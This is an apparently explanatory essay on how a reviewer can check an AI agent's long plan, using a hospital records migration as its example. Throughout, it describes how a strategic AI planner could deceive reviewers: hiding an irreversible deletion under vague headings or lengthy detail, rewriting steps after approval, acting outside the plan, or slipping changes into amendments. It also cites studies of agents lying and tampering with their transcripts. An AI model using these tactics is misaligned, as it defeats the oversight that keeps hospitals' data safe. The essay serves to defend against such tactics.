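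A buyer who sees three reported values of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 and takes them as typical will estimate the product's average at 0.88. The correct estimate for all ten is 0.545. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* makes the general point that receivers have to account for how the sender selected what they see, and that the sender has a reason to exploit a naive receiver.

Silence counts against the seller much less here than in the original game, because a seller with room for three facts must leave out the other seven, however good they are. The buyer also learns less from it. There is a 61 percent chance that at least one of the seven hidden values is below 0.1, but the buyer can't tell which products have such a value. At the hospital, the reviewer cares less about how good the hidden steps are on average than about whether one of them deletes the last copy of the scans.

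Fishman and Hagerty asked in 1990 how much discretion to allow a sender over what it discloses. A plan's reviewer could reduce that discretion by deciding in advance what the top level must contain. If one of its ten lines must list the irreversible steps, the planner can't blame a lack of space for leaving them out.

The buyer in this example at least knows that there are ten facts. Jiang's main example is a hedge fund that trades privately for a while before it opens to outside investors. The manager then shows them the most recent part of her trading record. They don't know when trading began, so they can't rule out earlier losses, however long the record is. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, she sometimes discloses early losses she could have left out. A planner could likewise report the latest tests of a migration script without revealing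 how many came before. The reviewer can't conclude that the list is complete just because it includes some failures.

Evidence can become even more selective when it passes through several agents. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain of agents. Each may receive evidence from the previous agent, adds an observation, and passes on a selection meant to make the next agent as optimistic as possible. As the chance that messages arrive approaches one, agents pass on only the most favourable kind of evidence in the equilibria that the researchers consider reasonable.

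This happens because every good signal in the record suggests that somebody left out a run of bad signals. When messages rarely get lost, those runs are longer, so only a very good signal outweighs the suspicion it creates. In Dye's model, by contrast, senders disclose more when they are more likely to have evidence. The chain resembles subagents reporting upward through the levels of a plan, but only if each subagent gains from making the level above it optimistic. Antić and Pei also mention a model in which the sender can show $k$ of $n$ values and typically doesn't show the highest ones, so a reviewer can't always assume that the visible steps are the best.

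### When the reviewer can only approve or reject

The planner in the recovery example wanted the highest possible score, so it gained from proving it was at 75 rather than 50. But reviewers usually only approve or reject a plan, and approval is worth the same to the planner whether the plan is excellent or barely acceptable. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows how this lets senders withhold information.

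Suppose plan quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the reviewer approves a plan if they expect its quality to be at least 3/4. If planners revealed the exact quality, a quarter of plans would win approval. Now suppose every planner whose plan has a quality of at least 1/2 says only that it does. The average quality of these plans is 3/4, so the reviewer approves all of them. Half of all plans now pass, and the reviewer would have rejected half of those if they had known the exact quality. Planners with the best plans have no reason to be more precise, since they already have approval, and planners whose plans fall below 1/2 can't make the same statement without lying.

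In this example from Shishkin and colleagues, the seller profits only from a premium bundle. In a variant, the seller also earns half as much from a basic product, which the buyer chooses if expected quality is between 1/2 and 3/4. The seller then does best by grouping products of quality between 1/4 and 5/16 with the best products, those above 11/16. The average quality of this group is exactly 3/4, so the buyer takes the premium bundle even when its quality is barely above 1/4. The seller's expected profit is 0.5625, compared with 0.375 under full disclosure.

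A plan heading such as "retire the old storage" can act like that mixed group, because it accurately describes both a careful archiving procedure and the deletion of the only copy. Giving the reviewer a third option, such as approving the plan but inspecting each edit, doesn't by itself remove the incentive to use such headings.

Full disclosure is still possible in these games. If the reviewer treats "at least 1/2" as exactly 1/2 and rejects the plan, planners above 3/4 have to give precise figures. Shishkin and colleagues show that the same game can support full disclosure, extensive withholding or something in between, depending on what senders expect receivers to infer. Planners would also have more reason to disclose if the reviewer could respond more finely than by approving or rejecting the plan. In Milgrom's original setting, the buyer could purchase any amount of the product, so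 the seller gained from every small improvement in the buyer's belief.

### How sceptical people are in practice

Unraveling depends on receivers assuming the worst about silence, and laboratory experiments suggest that people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

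With immediate feedback after every round, play moved toward unraveling because receivers could see what senders had been hiding. Reviewers of plans rarely get such feedback. If a plan deletes a set of scans, the hospital may not notice until a doctor asks for one, and by then people may not connect the loss to a line missing from the plan's top level.

A planner can also disclose a detail in a form that few people will read correctly. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested this in a companion experiment with 294 people over 30 rounds. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but chose how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20. A computer then generated that many numbers, which added up to the secret one. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender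 earned more for a high guess. After each round, both learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

Fewer than half of the reports contained at most five numbers. If receivers had been sceptical enough, every sender with a secret number above 1 would have kept the report simple. More than 72 percent of reports contained at least 15 numbers when the secret number was 1 or 2, and more than 72 percent contained at most five when it was 9 or 10.

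With the long reports, senders with a secret number of 2 earned 71.4 percent more than they would have under unraveling, while receivers earned 30 to 33 percent less. Receivers overestimated a secret number of 1 by 1.18 on average. Some of that error is unavoidable, since no guess could be too low, but with complex reports they also overestimated numbers in the middle of the range.

Most receivers understood what a long report meant. When the researchers asked afterwards about reports of 16 to 20 numbers, participants put the average secret number at 2.5. The true average was 3.6, so their stated beliefs were, if anything, too sceptical. Yet their guesses during the game averaged 4.2. Only 12.6 percent stated a belief above the true average, while about a third of those who took an arithmetic test overestimated their own score.

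Jin and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains part of this gap. A receiver who hurriedly adds a long list and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders with a 7 rarely send long lists, but an overconfident receiver trusts the sum and guesses 7. In the researchers' statistical model, naivety alone didn't reproduce the overestimates of middling numbers, but naivety and overconfidence together did. Participants were asked about their beliefs after the game and weren't paid for their answers, so the beliefs they stated may differ from the ones they held while playing.

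Feedback helped less here than it had with silence. Receivers made smaller errors in later rounds, but they still overestimated often enough for senders to profit from complexity. At the hospital, 20 honest leaf steps full of file paths and commands may therefore hide a detail from the reviewer as well as a vague heading would, especially if the reviewer is confident of reading them correctly.

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) found that people who sent vague messages profited by fooling the less sophisticated receivers. Requiring precise disclosure made the messages easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed anything.

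### What unraveling asks of a reviewer

A reviewer can rely on silence only if the planner makes statements that somebody can check. Confirming "Step 147 deletes the old storage" requires reading one step, but confirming "No step in this group deletes data" requires reading all 20 steps in the group, which is the reviewer's whole reading budget. Disclosure games usually let the sender prove both kinds of statement without effort, whereas a reviewer who can verify only one item also has to worry about who picks it. Software can sometimes make reading the group unnecessary. If the hospital removes the agent's permission to delete anything during the move, the reviewer can rely on the second statement, provided the agent cannot get around the restriction.

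The reviewer also needs to know what the planner knows. The hospital can require the planner to look up every fact that matters and name the file or command it used for each. The reviewer can then reject "not checked" as an answer.

A receiver will find it hard to stay sceptical of silence when the sender may not know the value. If the sender knows the value with probability 0.75 and the receiver treats every silence as 0, every informed sender with a value above 0 will speak. Nearly all the remaining silences will then come from senders who don't know the value, and the average value behind them will be 1/2. The receiver now has a good reason to be lenient, but once senders expect leniency, informed senders with low values will go quiet again.

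A fixed rule can prevent this. The hospital's software could send back any plan whose top level leaves the question about irreversible steps blank, however trustworthy the planner has seemed. A fallible planner that forgot to check for such steps would have to check and resubmit. A strategic planner would have to admit the harmful step or give a false answer, which the reviewer could catch only by checking the lower-level steps.

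## Fixing the full plan before anyone chooses what to open

Checking the lower-level steps helps only if those steps existed before the reviewer asked to see them. A planner could store only the headings and write the steps under a heading when someone opens it. This saves computing time, since most headings stay closed, but it lets the planner tailor the steps to the reviewer's request.

Suppose the hospital's planner works this way and plans to delete the only copy of some scans. The reviewer opens "retire the old storage", and the planner writes 20 steps that archive every file, verify the archive and keep the old disks for 90 days. The reviewer finds nothing wrong and approves the plan. When the agent reaches that part of the job, it writes the steps again and this time includes the deletion. Even a reviewer with time to open all ten groups would read 200 harmless steps, and the damage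 would still be 100.

Details written on demand can mislead even when the planner is honest. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so expanding the same heading twice can produce different steps. If the steps the reviewer sees convert dates of birth correctly, the reviewer learns that the planner can get this right, but the steps the agent later executes may still swap day and month.

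### The order of events

A committed plan removes this freedom if everyone acts in the right order:

1. The planner writes every leaf step and the headings above them.
2. Software outside the planner's control locks the whole plan.
3. Someone other than the planner chooses which steps to open.
4. The reviewer's software checks that each opened step matches the locked one.
5. The agent executes the locked steps and nothing else.

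The lock has to cover the order of the steps as well as their text, because "delete the old copy" is safe after "verify the new copy" but could lose the data if it comes first.

The planner now has to write 200 leaf steps even for a plan that the reviewer rejects. It can't write some of them until it has looked at the hospital's systems, for example to learn the database field names. It can read those systems first, while software blocks it from changing anything, and then write the plan.

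### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and the width of arteries. If researchers wait until they have seen the data to choose the main measure, called the primary outcome, they can pick whichever came out best. Trial registration is meant to prevent this by having them declare the primary outcome in a public registry in advance.

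Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered in advance.

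Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have made one of those measures the main result, the share of positive trials might have stayed close to its earlier level. Luck alone can produce many such benefits. If a trial tests a worthless drug on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one significant benefit is $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or about 40 percent.

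Registration may still account for only part of the fall. Since every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60 and 64 percent), so tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit, and the institute had become more directly involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their data do not establish a cause.

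### Two ways to lock a plan

A reader can compare one registered outcome with a published paper by eye, but checking a 200-step plan requires software. The simplest way to fix the plan is for the hospital's software to save a submitted copy that the planner has no permission to change or delete. When the reviewer opens step 147, the software shows the text from this copy, and the agent later executes the instructions from the same copy.

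This works as long as the planner can't get into the store. An agent moving a hospital's records may have broad access to the hospital's systems, so the store should be on a machine that the agent can't access with its credentials. This is a practical concern because agents in the Hugging Face incident tried out ways to tamper with their own transcripts.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, is useful when the planner or its supplier keeps the plan. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string under a good hash function. A hash tree lets the reviewer check one step without the rest of the plan, whereas a reviewer who stored a single hash of the entire plan would need the entire plan to check it.

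Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such a tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Applied to a plan, each leaf step $d_i$ gets a hash, and each pair of neighbouring hashes gets a parent:

$$\text{leaf} = H(0, d_i), \qquad \text{parent} = H(1, \text{left}, \text{right}).$$

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a parent as a leaf step. The hash at the top, the root, depends on every word of every step. The reviewer stores the root and the number of steps before choosing what to open.

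For a plan with four steps, $d_0$ to $d_3$, the reviewer might open $d_2$. The planner supplies its text and two hashes, the one for $d_3$ and the parent of $d_0$ and $d_1$. The reviewer's software then does the following:

1. It hashes the text of $d_2$.
2. It combines the result with the hash of $d_3$ to get their parent.
3. It combines that parent with the parent of $d_0$ and $d_1$ to get a root.
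4. It compares this root with the stored one.

If the planner has changed even a single character of $d_2$, the roots differ. It can't make them match by supplying different hashes, because it would have to find new inputs that produce the old root.

Doubling the number of steps in the plan adds only one hash to this check. A 200-step plan falls between $2^7 = 128$ and $2^8 = 256$ steps, so the planner has to supply at most 8 hashes for an opened step. With a common hash length of 32 bytes, that is at most 256 bytes, so the reviewer spends almost all their time reading the step.

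Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can defeat auditing by showing different people different versions of the log. A planner could likewise give the reviewer the root of a harmless plan and the execution software the root of another. The reviewer therefore has to name one root in the approval, and the execution software has to check every step against it.

Neither lock covers what a step merely refers to. If step 147 reads "run the cleanup script", the planner can edit the script without changing the step. The locked step has to contain the script or its hash, along with any settings that determine what the script deletes.

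### Questioning a saved copy

Research on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, suggests a way to commit an AI to details that nobody has written down. In tests with human debaters, researchers found that a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning after hearing the objection. They proposed cross-examination as a remedy. The debate software saves a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question this copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate. Unless the debater settled the details in advance, the copy may contradict what the debater says later, and the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge.

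Because nobody can copy a human debater, the researchers suggested bringing in a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement. This gives debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes about what they mean.

The hospital could save a copy of the planner when it submits its ten headings. The reviewer might ask the original whether "retire the old storage" removes the only copy of anything, then ask the saved copy, which has not received that question, which disks the hospital may return to the supplier on the day of the move. If the original answers that every scan will stay on the old disks for 90 days and the saved copy lists those disks for immediate return, the reviewer knows which group to open.

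Consistent answers can still be false. Two copies of the same model may arrive at the same cover story without communicating, especially if the question makes the safe answer obvious. A fallible planner may also contradict itself because its answers vary. In theory, cross-examination lets a judge with little time settle questions that rest on much larger arguments than debate alone can handle, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. An agent can also answer truthfully and later do something else, so cross-examination can supplement a lock but can't replace it.

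### Approving one transaction and signing another

The February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows what can happen when people approve a display that doesn't match what the system will execute. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, several people had to approve a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets. Attackers had altered the display, so the signers saw a legitimate transaction but authorized a different one that gave the attackers control of the money. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

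Having several signers didn't help, because they all relied on the same false display. Bybit (2025) said that outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems and that the attackers had got in through the supplier of the wallet software. The signers could have checked the transaction's full details on a separate hardware device, but an analyst whose firm investigated the theft told Communications of the ACM that they approved it without doing so.

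Unlike the Bybit attackers, who were outsiders, a strategic planner would be a party to the approval, but a reviewer is vulnerable in the same way if the planner controls the screen. A hash check doesn't help if the planner's software runs it and displays a green tick. The hospital needs to run the check itself and show the reviewer the exact text that the execution software will use. The reviewer also has to look at that text, which the Bybit signers apparently did not do.

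### Agents that depart from their plans

Agents often depart from their plans without any outside attack. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested three models on simulated household tasks, website tasks and software repairs. Each model wrote a plan and passed it to an ordinary agent loop, which could read the plan but did not have to follow it. A run counted as following its plan if the agent carried out every scorable step in the declared order.

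Between 12 and 68 percent of runs kept to their plan, depending on the model and the benchmark. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On one set of website tasks, the model Qwen3.6 kept to 59 percent of plans with four or five steps but only 5 percent of plans with more than ten. The test is strict, because one missed step fails the whole run. If an agent had an independent 99 percent chance of carrying out each step, it would complete a 200-step plan only 13 percent of the time.

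The same test allows extra actions between the declared steps, so an agent that carried out all 200 steps of the hospital's plan and also deleted the scans would pass. The study also measured departures from a plan, not deception, and an agent that skips a step may be responding sensibly to something it has just found.

Two studies of simulated games come closer to the question of intent. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announced their next move, and researchers compared each announcement with the actual move. They classed 44 percent of announcements as dishonest when agents had no permission to lie and 65 percent when they did. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. But this method also classes an announcement as dishonest if the agent merely changed its plan afterward.

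*When Agents Lie* records each agent's private plan before its public announcement. In the most deceptive conditions, more than 90 percent of the announcements that agents broke already contradicted their private plans, so those agents had not changed their minds at the last moment. The rate varied with the conditions, and games among rivals can reward bluffing in ways that planning a database move does not. So the figures don't predict how often a planner would deceive a hospital, but they are a good reason not to rely on an announcement alone.

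### Allowing only the locked steps

The hospital can enforce the plan by sending all of the agent's actions through execution software that compares each one with the next locked step and refuses any that doesn't match. The agent must have no other way to reach the database, or it could bypass the check.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* also tested executors, programs that make an agent follow the structure of its plan. The executors raised the success rate from 48 to 92 percent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on the software repairs. These gains are not evidence for freezing a plan. The best executor for the household tasks tried several candidate plans and kept the most promising result, but a hospital can't try several plans on the only copy of its scans.

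An exact match is also too rigid for some steps. A copying job may fail because of a brief network fault, and trying again shouldn't require the reviewer's permission. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a delegation envelope, a set of actions authorized in advance. The agent acts freely within the envelope, asks at its edge, and outside it either seeks approval or does nothing. In their example, an agent that rebooks business trips may reserve a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200 dollars, but must ask before it changes an international trip. The hospital's envelope could allow three attempts at each copy and forbid any change to the old storage until the copies pass verification.

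Armesto and Kolb's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Writing a good envelope may be hard because a strategic planner could exploit any leeway it allows. For example, "retry the copy" is easy to limit, but "fix any problems with the copy" could cover almost anything.

### Harmful steps that stay in the plan

A lock preserves bad steps along with good ones. The fallible planner's four mistakes stay in the hospital's plan until somebody finds them. The lock can make things worse if the agent would otherwise have noticed and corrected a mistake during the work. The strategic planner can still put its harmful step where the reviewer is unlikely to look. But the step now has to stay there, so anyone who opens it will read what the agent is going to do. The more steps the reviewer draws at random, the more likely the selection is to include the harmful one.

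A planner can also commit to a step that is too vague to limit what the agent does. "Remove redundant files" stays the same after the lock, but the agent decides later which files are redundant. The hospital can require each leaf step to include its exact command, the files it affects and the result that counts as success. Software can reject steps that lack any of these, but it can't tell whether the list of files is correct.

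A harmful act may also be missing from the plan. The planner could write 200 harmless steps and have the agent perform the deletion as an extra action. The reviewer could open every step without finding it, so only the restriction on execution protects the hospital.

A combination of steps can also cause harm. Armesto and Kolb note that a company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. In the hospital's plan, step 31 might exclude scans in an outdated format from the copying job, and step 147 might erase the old storage after the job succeeds. A reviewer who opens only one of these steps may find it reasonable. To prevent the loss, either the reviewer has to open both steps, or the execution software has to require proof that a second copy of each file exists before it allows the deletion.

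### Changing a locked plan

Most 200-step plans need changes once the agent starts working on a real database. Suppose the agent finds halfway through the move that the scans take up more space than the new system has. A lock that allows no changes would leave the hospital with half its records in each system, but the lock has little value if the agent is allowed to rewrite the remaining steps on its own.

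The planner can write alternatives for some of these cases into the original plan, such as "if space runs out, stop copying and keep using the old system". The reviewer can open these alternatives like any other steps. In other cases, the agent should stop at a safe point and submit an amendment with the steps it would change, the new text and an explanation of what happened.

Each amendment should go at the end of the record, with the original steps left in place, so that anyone can later compare what the reviewer first approved with what the agent did. Hash trees suit this well. Laurie and colleagues describe a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that a longer record begins with exactly the same entries as an earlier one. If the planner adds 12 entries to the original 200, a proof of at most 9 hashes shows that the first 200 are unchanged.

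An amendment doesn't need a new approval if it only makes the existing rules stricter, such as by reducing the number of permitted retries from three to two. Armesto and Kolb show that every action allowed after such a change was also allowed before it. Adding a tool or an action, or splitting a broad step into smaller ones, doesn't qualify because it may allow something new.

Dropping a step can make a plan less safe, even if the plan looks stricter because the agent does less. If the agent drops "verify the copied scans", the later deletion becomes dangerous even though its text hasn't changed. The hospital should therefore treat omitted or reordered steps as revisions that need approval.

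A strategic planner could also exploit amendments. It could win approval for a harmless plan, wait until the reviewer has finished opening steps, and then report an obstacle and request a change it describes as small. Such a request may get little scrutiny. In Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject single actions far less often than plans, though single actions may also warrant rejection less often. To guard against this, the hospital can lock the amended plan as a new version and have someone choose again which steps to open, both from the changed steps and from the later steps that depend on them.

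## One check only: the planner's choice or the reviewer's

Locking a plan doesn't settle who should choose the steps to open. Economists have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which a sender who knows several facts describes them to a receiver, who can verify only one before deciding. In some cases, the receiver does just as well when the sender chooses which fact to verify, though letting the receiver choose seems safer.

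### Two scores and a threshold

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) describe a job applicant who tells an employer how well he did in two previous jobs. The employer wants to hire him only if his average performance was good enough, but has time to interview only one of his former employers.

In the hospital's plan, the two facts could be scores for how safely it copies the records and how safely it retires the old storage. Suppose each score, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a plan deserves approval if $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1$. Half of all plans meet this standard. The planner wants approval whether or not the plan deserves it. The reviewer wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible and can check only one score.

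A reviewer who ignores the planner can check $x_1$ and approve if it is at least 1/2. That decision is wrong a quarter of the time. The reviewer could instead ask for both scores, check one at random and approve if the planner reported it correctly. This does no better, because a planner with a bad plan can report one score truthfully and inflate the other. Half of the bad plans pass, so a quarter of all decisions are wrong.

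Now suppose the planner chooses which score to show, and the reviewer approves if it is at least 2/3. The reviewer makes mistakes in three regions of the square of possible scores:

- **Both scores are below 2/3 but add up to at least 1**, such as 0.6 and 0.6. The reviewer rejects a good plan. This region is a triangle with corners at (1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 2/3).
- **The first score is at least 2/3 but the sum is below 1**, such as 0.8 and 0.1. The reviewer approves a bad plan. The corners are (2/3, 0), (1, 0) and (2/3, 1/3).
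- **The second score is at least 2/3 but the sum is below 1**, such as 0.1 and 0.8. The reviewer again approves a bad plan. The corners are (0, 2/3), (0, 1) and (1/3, 2/3).

Each triangle has two sides of length 1/3 and an area of 1/18, so the total probability of error is 1/6. For any threshold $z$ of at least 1/2, the error is

$$\frac{(2z-1)^2}{2} + (1-z)^2,$$

which is smallest at $z = 2/3$. A lower threshold lets in too many bad plans, and a higher one keeps out too many good ones.

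Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule can do better, including rules that let the reviewer choose. Consider three plans with scores (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6), of which only the first is good. Rejecting the first plan is a mistake. If the reviewer approves it after checking one score, a planner whose bad plan has the same score there could have sent the same message and passed the same check. So under any rule, the error probabilities for the three plans add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein sort half of all possible pairs of scores into triples like this one. At least a third of the decisions in that half must be wrong, so the overall error is at least 1/6.

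### When a random choice is better

The reviewer loses nothing by letting the planner choose in this example, because one high score is good evidence of a high total. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Suppose each testimony can take ten forms, all equally likely, so the testimonies match in 10 of the 100 possible pairs. The judge learns nothing about whether they match from hearing only one.

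If the judge uses a fixed rule with no random draw, the lawyer in effect chooses the witness, and the judge decides at least 9 of the 100 pairs wrongly. The judge can do better by asking the lawyer to describe both testimonies and then investigating one at random. When the testimonies match, the lawyer has to misdescribe one of them, and the judge catches this half the time. This reduces the expected number of wrong decisions to 5 in 100.

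A plan has the same structure when two steps are harmful only in combination. In the hospital's plan, step 31 leaves some scans uncopied and step 147 erases the old storage. If the planner chooses which one to show, the reviewer sees a step that looks reasonable by itself. If the planner must first describe both, accurate descriptions reveal the conflict, and if one description is false, checking one of the two steps at random has an even chance of exposing it.

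The planner and the reviewer can also share the choice. Suppose a plan has three features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and deserves approval if at least two are good. Without a random draw, the reviewer is wrong at least a quarter of the time. If the planner names two features it claims are good and the reviewer checks one of them at random, the error rate falls to 3/16.

### Learning everything from one test

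A random check can sometimes reveal far more than the fact it covers. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) considers a job candidate who knows his skill in mathematics, $x$, and in coding, $y$. He wants the firm to believe his total, $x + y$, is as high as possible, and the firm can test only one skill. If he chooses the test, he picks his better subject. The firm then learns that score exactly but knows only that the other is lower.

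Instead, the firm can ask him to report $p = x/(x+y)$, the share of his total skill that is in mathematics. It gives him the mathematics test with probability $p$ and the coding test otherwise. A candidate with $x = 0.6$ and $y = 0.2$ should report 0.75. If the firm tests mathematics and finds 0.6, it infers a total of $0.6/0.75 = 0.8$, so his coding skill must be 0.2. If it tests coding and finds 0.2, it infers the same total from $0.2/0.25 = 0.8$, so his mathematics skill must be 0.6.

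Suppose he reports 0.5 instead. A mathematics test now makes the firm infer a total of 1.2, and a coding test makes it infer 0.4. These are equally likely, so the average is still 0.8. In general, a false report $\hat p$ strictly between 0 and 1 produces an average impression of

$$\hat p \cdot \frac{x}{\hat p} + (1-\hat p)\cdot\frac{y}{1-\hat p} = x+y.$$

The candidate gains nothing by lying, and one who dislikes risk strictly prefers the truth, because a lie makes the impression he leaves uncertain.

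Whether one check can reveal everything depends on how the sender's payoff combines the facts. A payoff is submodular if a good value on one fact adds no more when the others are good than when they are bad. The facts are then substitutes, as when an employer needs someone excellent at either mathematics or coding. A payoff is strictly supermodular if a good value on one fact adds more when the others are good. The facts are then complements, as when the job requires both skills. Carroll and Egorov show that full learning is possible with submodular payoffs and impossible with strictly supermodular ones.

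The case of two facts shows why. Let $V$ be the sender's payoff if the receiver believes both facts are good, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the payoffs if only the first or only the second is good. Suppose a sender caught lying gets nothing. A sender with only the first fact good can claim both, and the lie succeeds if the receiver checks the first fact, which happens with probability $p_1$. To make honesty at least as attractive, the receiver needs $V_1 \geq p_1 V$. The same argument for the second fact gives $V_2 \geq p_2 V$. Since $p_1 + p_2 = 1$, adding these conditions gives

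$$V_1 + V_2 \geq V.$$

If both facts together are worth 100 and each alone is worth 60, checking each fact half the time deters lies about either one. If each alone is worth 30, the receiver would have to check each fact at least 70 percent of the time, which is impossible with one check.

Suppose a planner earned one point for every safe step in a 200-step plan, and nothing if the reviewer caught it lying. If 199 steps were safe, the planner could admit to the bad one and earn 199 points. If it claimed all 200 were safe and the reviewer checked one at random, it would have a 199 in 200 chance of earning 200 points, which also averages 199. A single check would therefore remove the gain from lying. But approval of a plan is often all or nothing. If the reviewer rejects any plan with a harmful step, admitting to that step earns nothing, and the planner gains from any lie that has a chance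 of success.

### Naming the best items

*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) studies a seller who knows which of a product's attributes are good and a buyer who can check one before deciding whether to buy. The seller wants a sale whatever the quality, so if the buyer couldn't check anything, every seller would send whichever message sold best, and the message could not influence the purchase. The check gives the message a possible use, because it can influence which attribute the buyer checks.

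In the equilibria that Ball and Gao construct, the seller names the $k$ best attributes without ranking them or saying whether they are good. The buyer checks one of these at random and buys if it is good. In their numerical example, a product has four attributes, the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and each good attribute is worth 1 to the buyer. At a price of 1.5, the outcomes are:

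| What the seller names | Chance of a sale | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.75 |
| The best attribute | 80% | 0.80 |
| The two best | 70% | 0.85 |
| The three best | 60% | 0.83 |

Both sides gain from the seller's guidance at this price. The seller points the buyer to a favourable attribute, but the buyer allows for that and learns more if even a recommended attribute turns out to be bad. The buyer's gain disappears at a price of 1.67, where checking the seller's single best attribute is no better than picking one without guidance. Above that price, the arrangement no longer works.

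The seller can't credibly direct the buyer to the worst attributes. If the buyer believed the seller was pointing to a weak attribute, finding it good would impress the buyer, so the seller would point to a strong one instead. Similarly, a strategic planner asked for its riskiest step has a reason to name a safe step that looks risky.

Ball and Gao also derive a limit on what one check can achieve. Let $q_j$ be the chance of a sale when $j$ attributes are good. In any equilibrium,

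$$q_{j-1} \geq \frac{j-1}{j}\,q_j.$$

If a plan's 200 steps are the attributes and the reviewer can open only one, the reviewer will approve plans with one bad step at least 99.5 percent as often as flawless plans. A planner with one bad step can send the same message as a planner with none, and the reviewer will notice only by opening that step. This limit treats all steps alike and averages over every position the bad step could have. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who opens 20 steps would approve the flawed plans at least 90 percent as often. Better questions and a cleverer choice of steps can't overcome the limit unless the reviewer has some other way to tell which steps are more likely to be harmful.

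### An experiment with two cards

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2023), Burdea, Montero and Sefton tested whether it matters in practice who controls the check. They recruited 540 students at the University of Nottingham, who played 30 rounds as either senders or receivers. In each round, the sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and reported their values to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in some sessions and at least 9 in others. Senders earned a point, worth 50 pence, for every acceptance, and receivers earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

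Participants played one of three games. In the first, the receiver saw no cards. In the second, the receiver chose one card to see after hearing the sender's claims. In the third, the sender chose which card to show. The researchers used the same card draws in all three games and ran each combination of game and threshold with eight separate groups of players.

Both games with a visible card have several equilibria. In those that are best for the receiver, the receiver accepts a hand only if it contains a card of at least 7 when the threshold is 11, or at least 6 when the threshold is 9. These equilibria give the receiver the same payoff whoever chooses the visible card, so the researchers predicted that receivers would earn the same either way. The table compares that prediction with what receivers earned per round.

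| Good hand | Who chose the card | Predicted points | Actual points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 11 | No card shown | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| At least 11 | Receiver | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| At least 11 | Sender | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| At least 9 | No card shown | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| At least 9 | Receiver | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| At least 9 | Sender | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Seeing a card helped receivers considerably, but choosing it themselves gave them no statistically significant advantage. At both thresholds, they earned slightly more when they chose the card, and eight groups per game may be too few to detect a small benefit. In the games with a visible card, receivers fell significantly short of the prediction only when the sender chose it.

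The averages are similar, but behaviour differed greatly. With a threshold of 11, senders who chose the card showed the higher one 96 percent of the time. When receivers chose, they checked the higher claim only 65 percent of the time, apparently so that senders couldn't predict their choice. As a result, when a hand contained a card of at least 7, receivers saw such a card 97 percent of the time if the sender chose and 66 percent if the receiver chose.

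Choosing the card helped receivers catch lies. They found a false claim in 30 percent of the hands that senders had described as good, compared with less than 4 percent when the sender chose. They accepted 44 percent of bad hands that contained a high card, compared with 68 percent when the sender chose. But they also accepted 23 percent of bad hands without a high card, compared with 14 percent when the sender chose.

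Receivers were more lenient after choosing the card themselves. If its value matched the claim, they usually accepted the hand even when the value was low. Burdea and colleagues suggest that an illusion of control may have made receivers too confident in their checks. A reviewer who opens a few steps and finds them accurately described could make the same mistake, since an accurately described step can still be unsafe.

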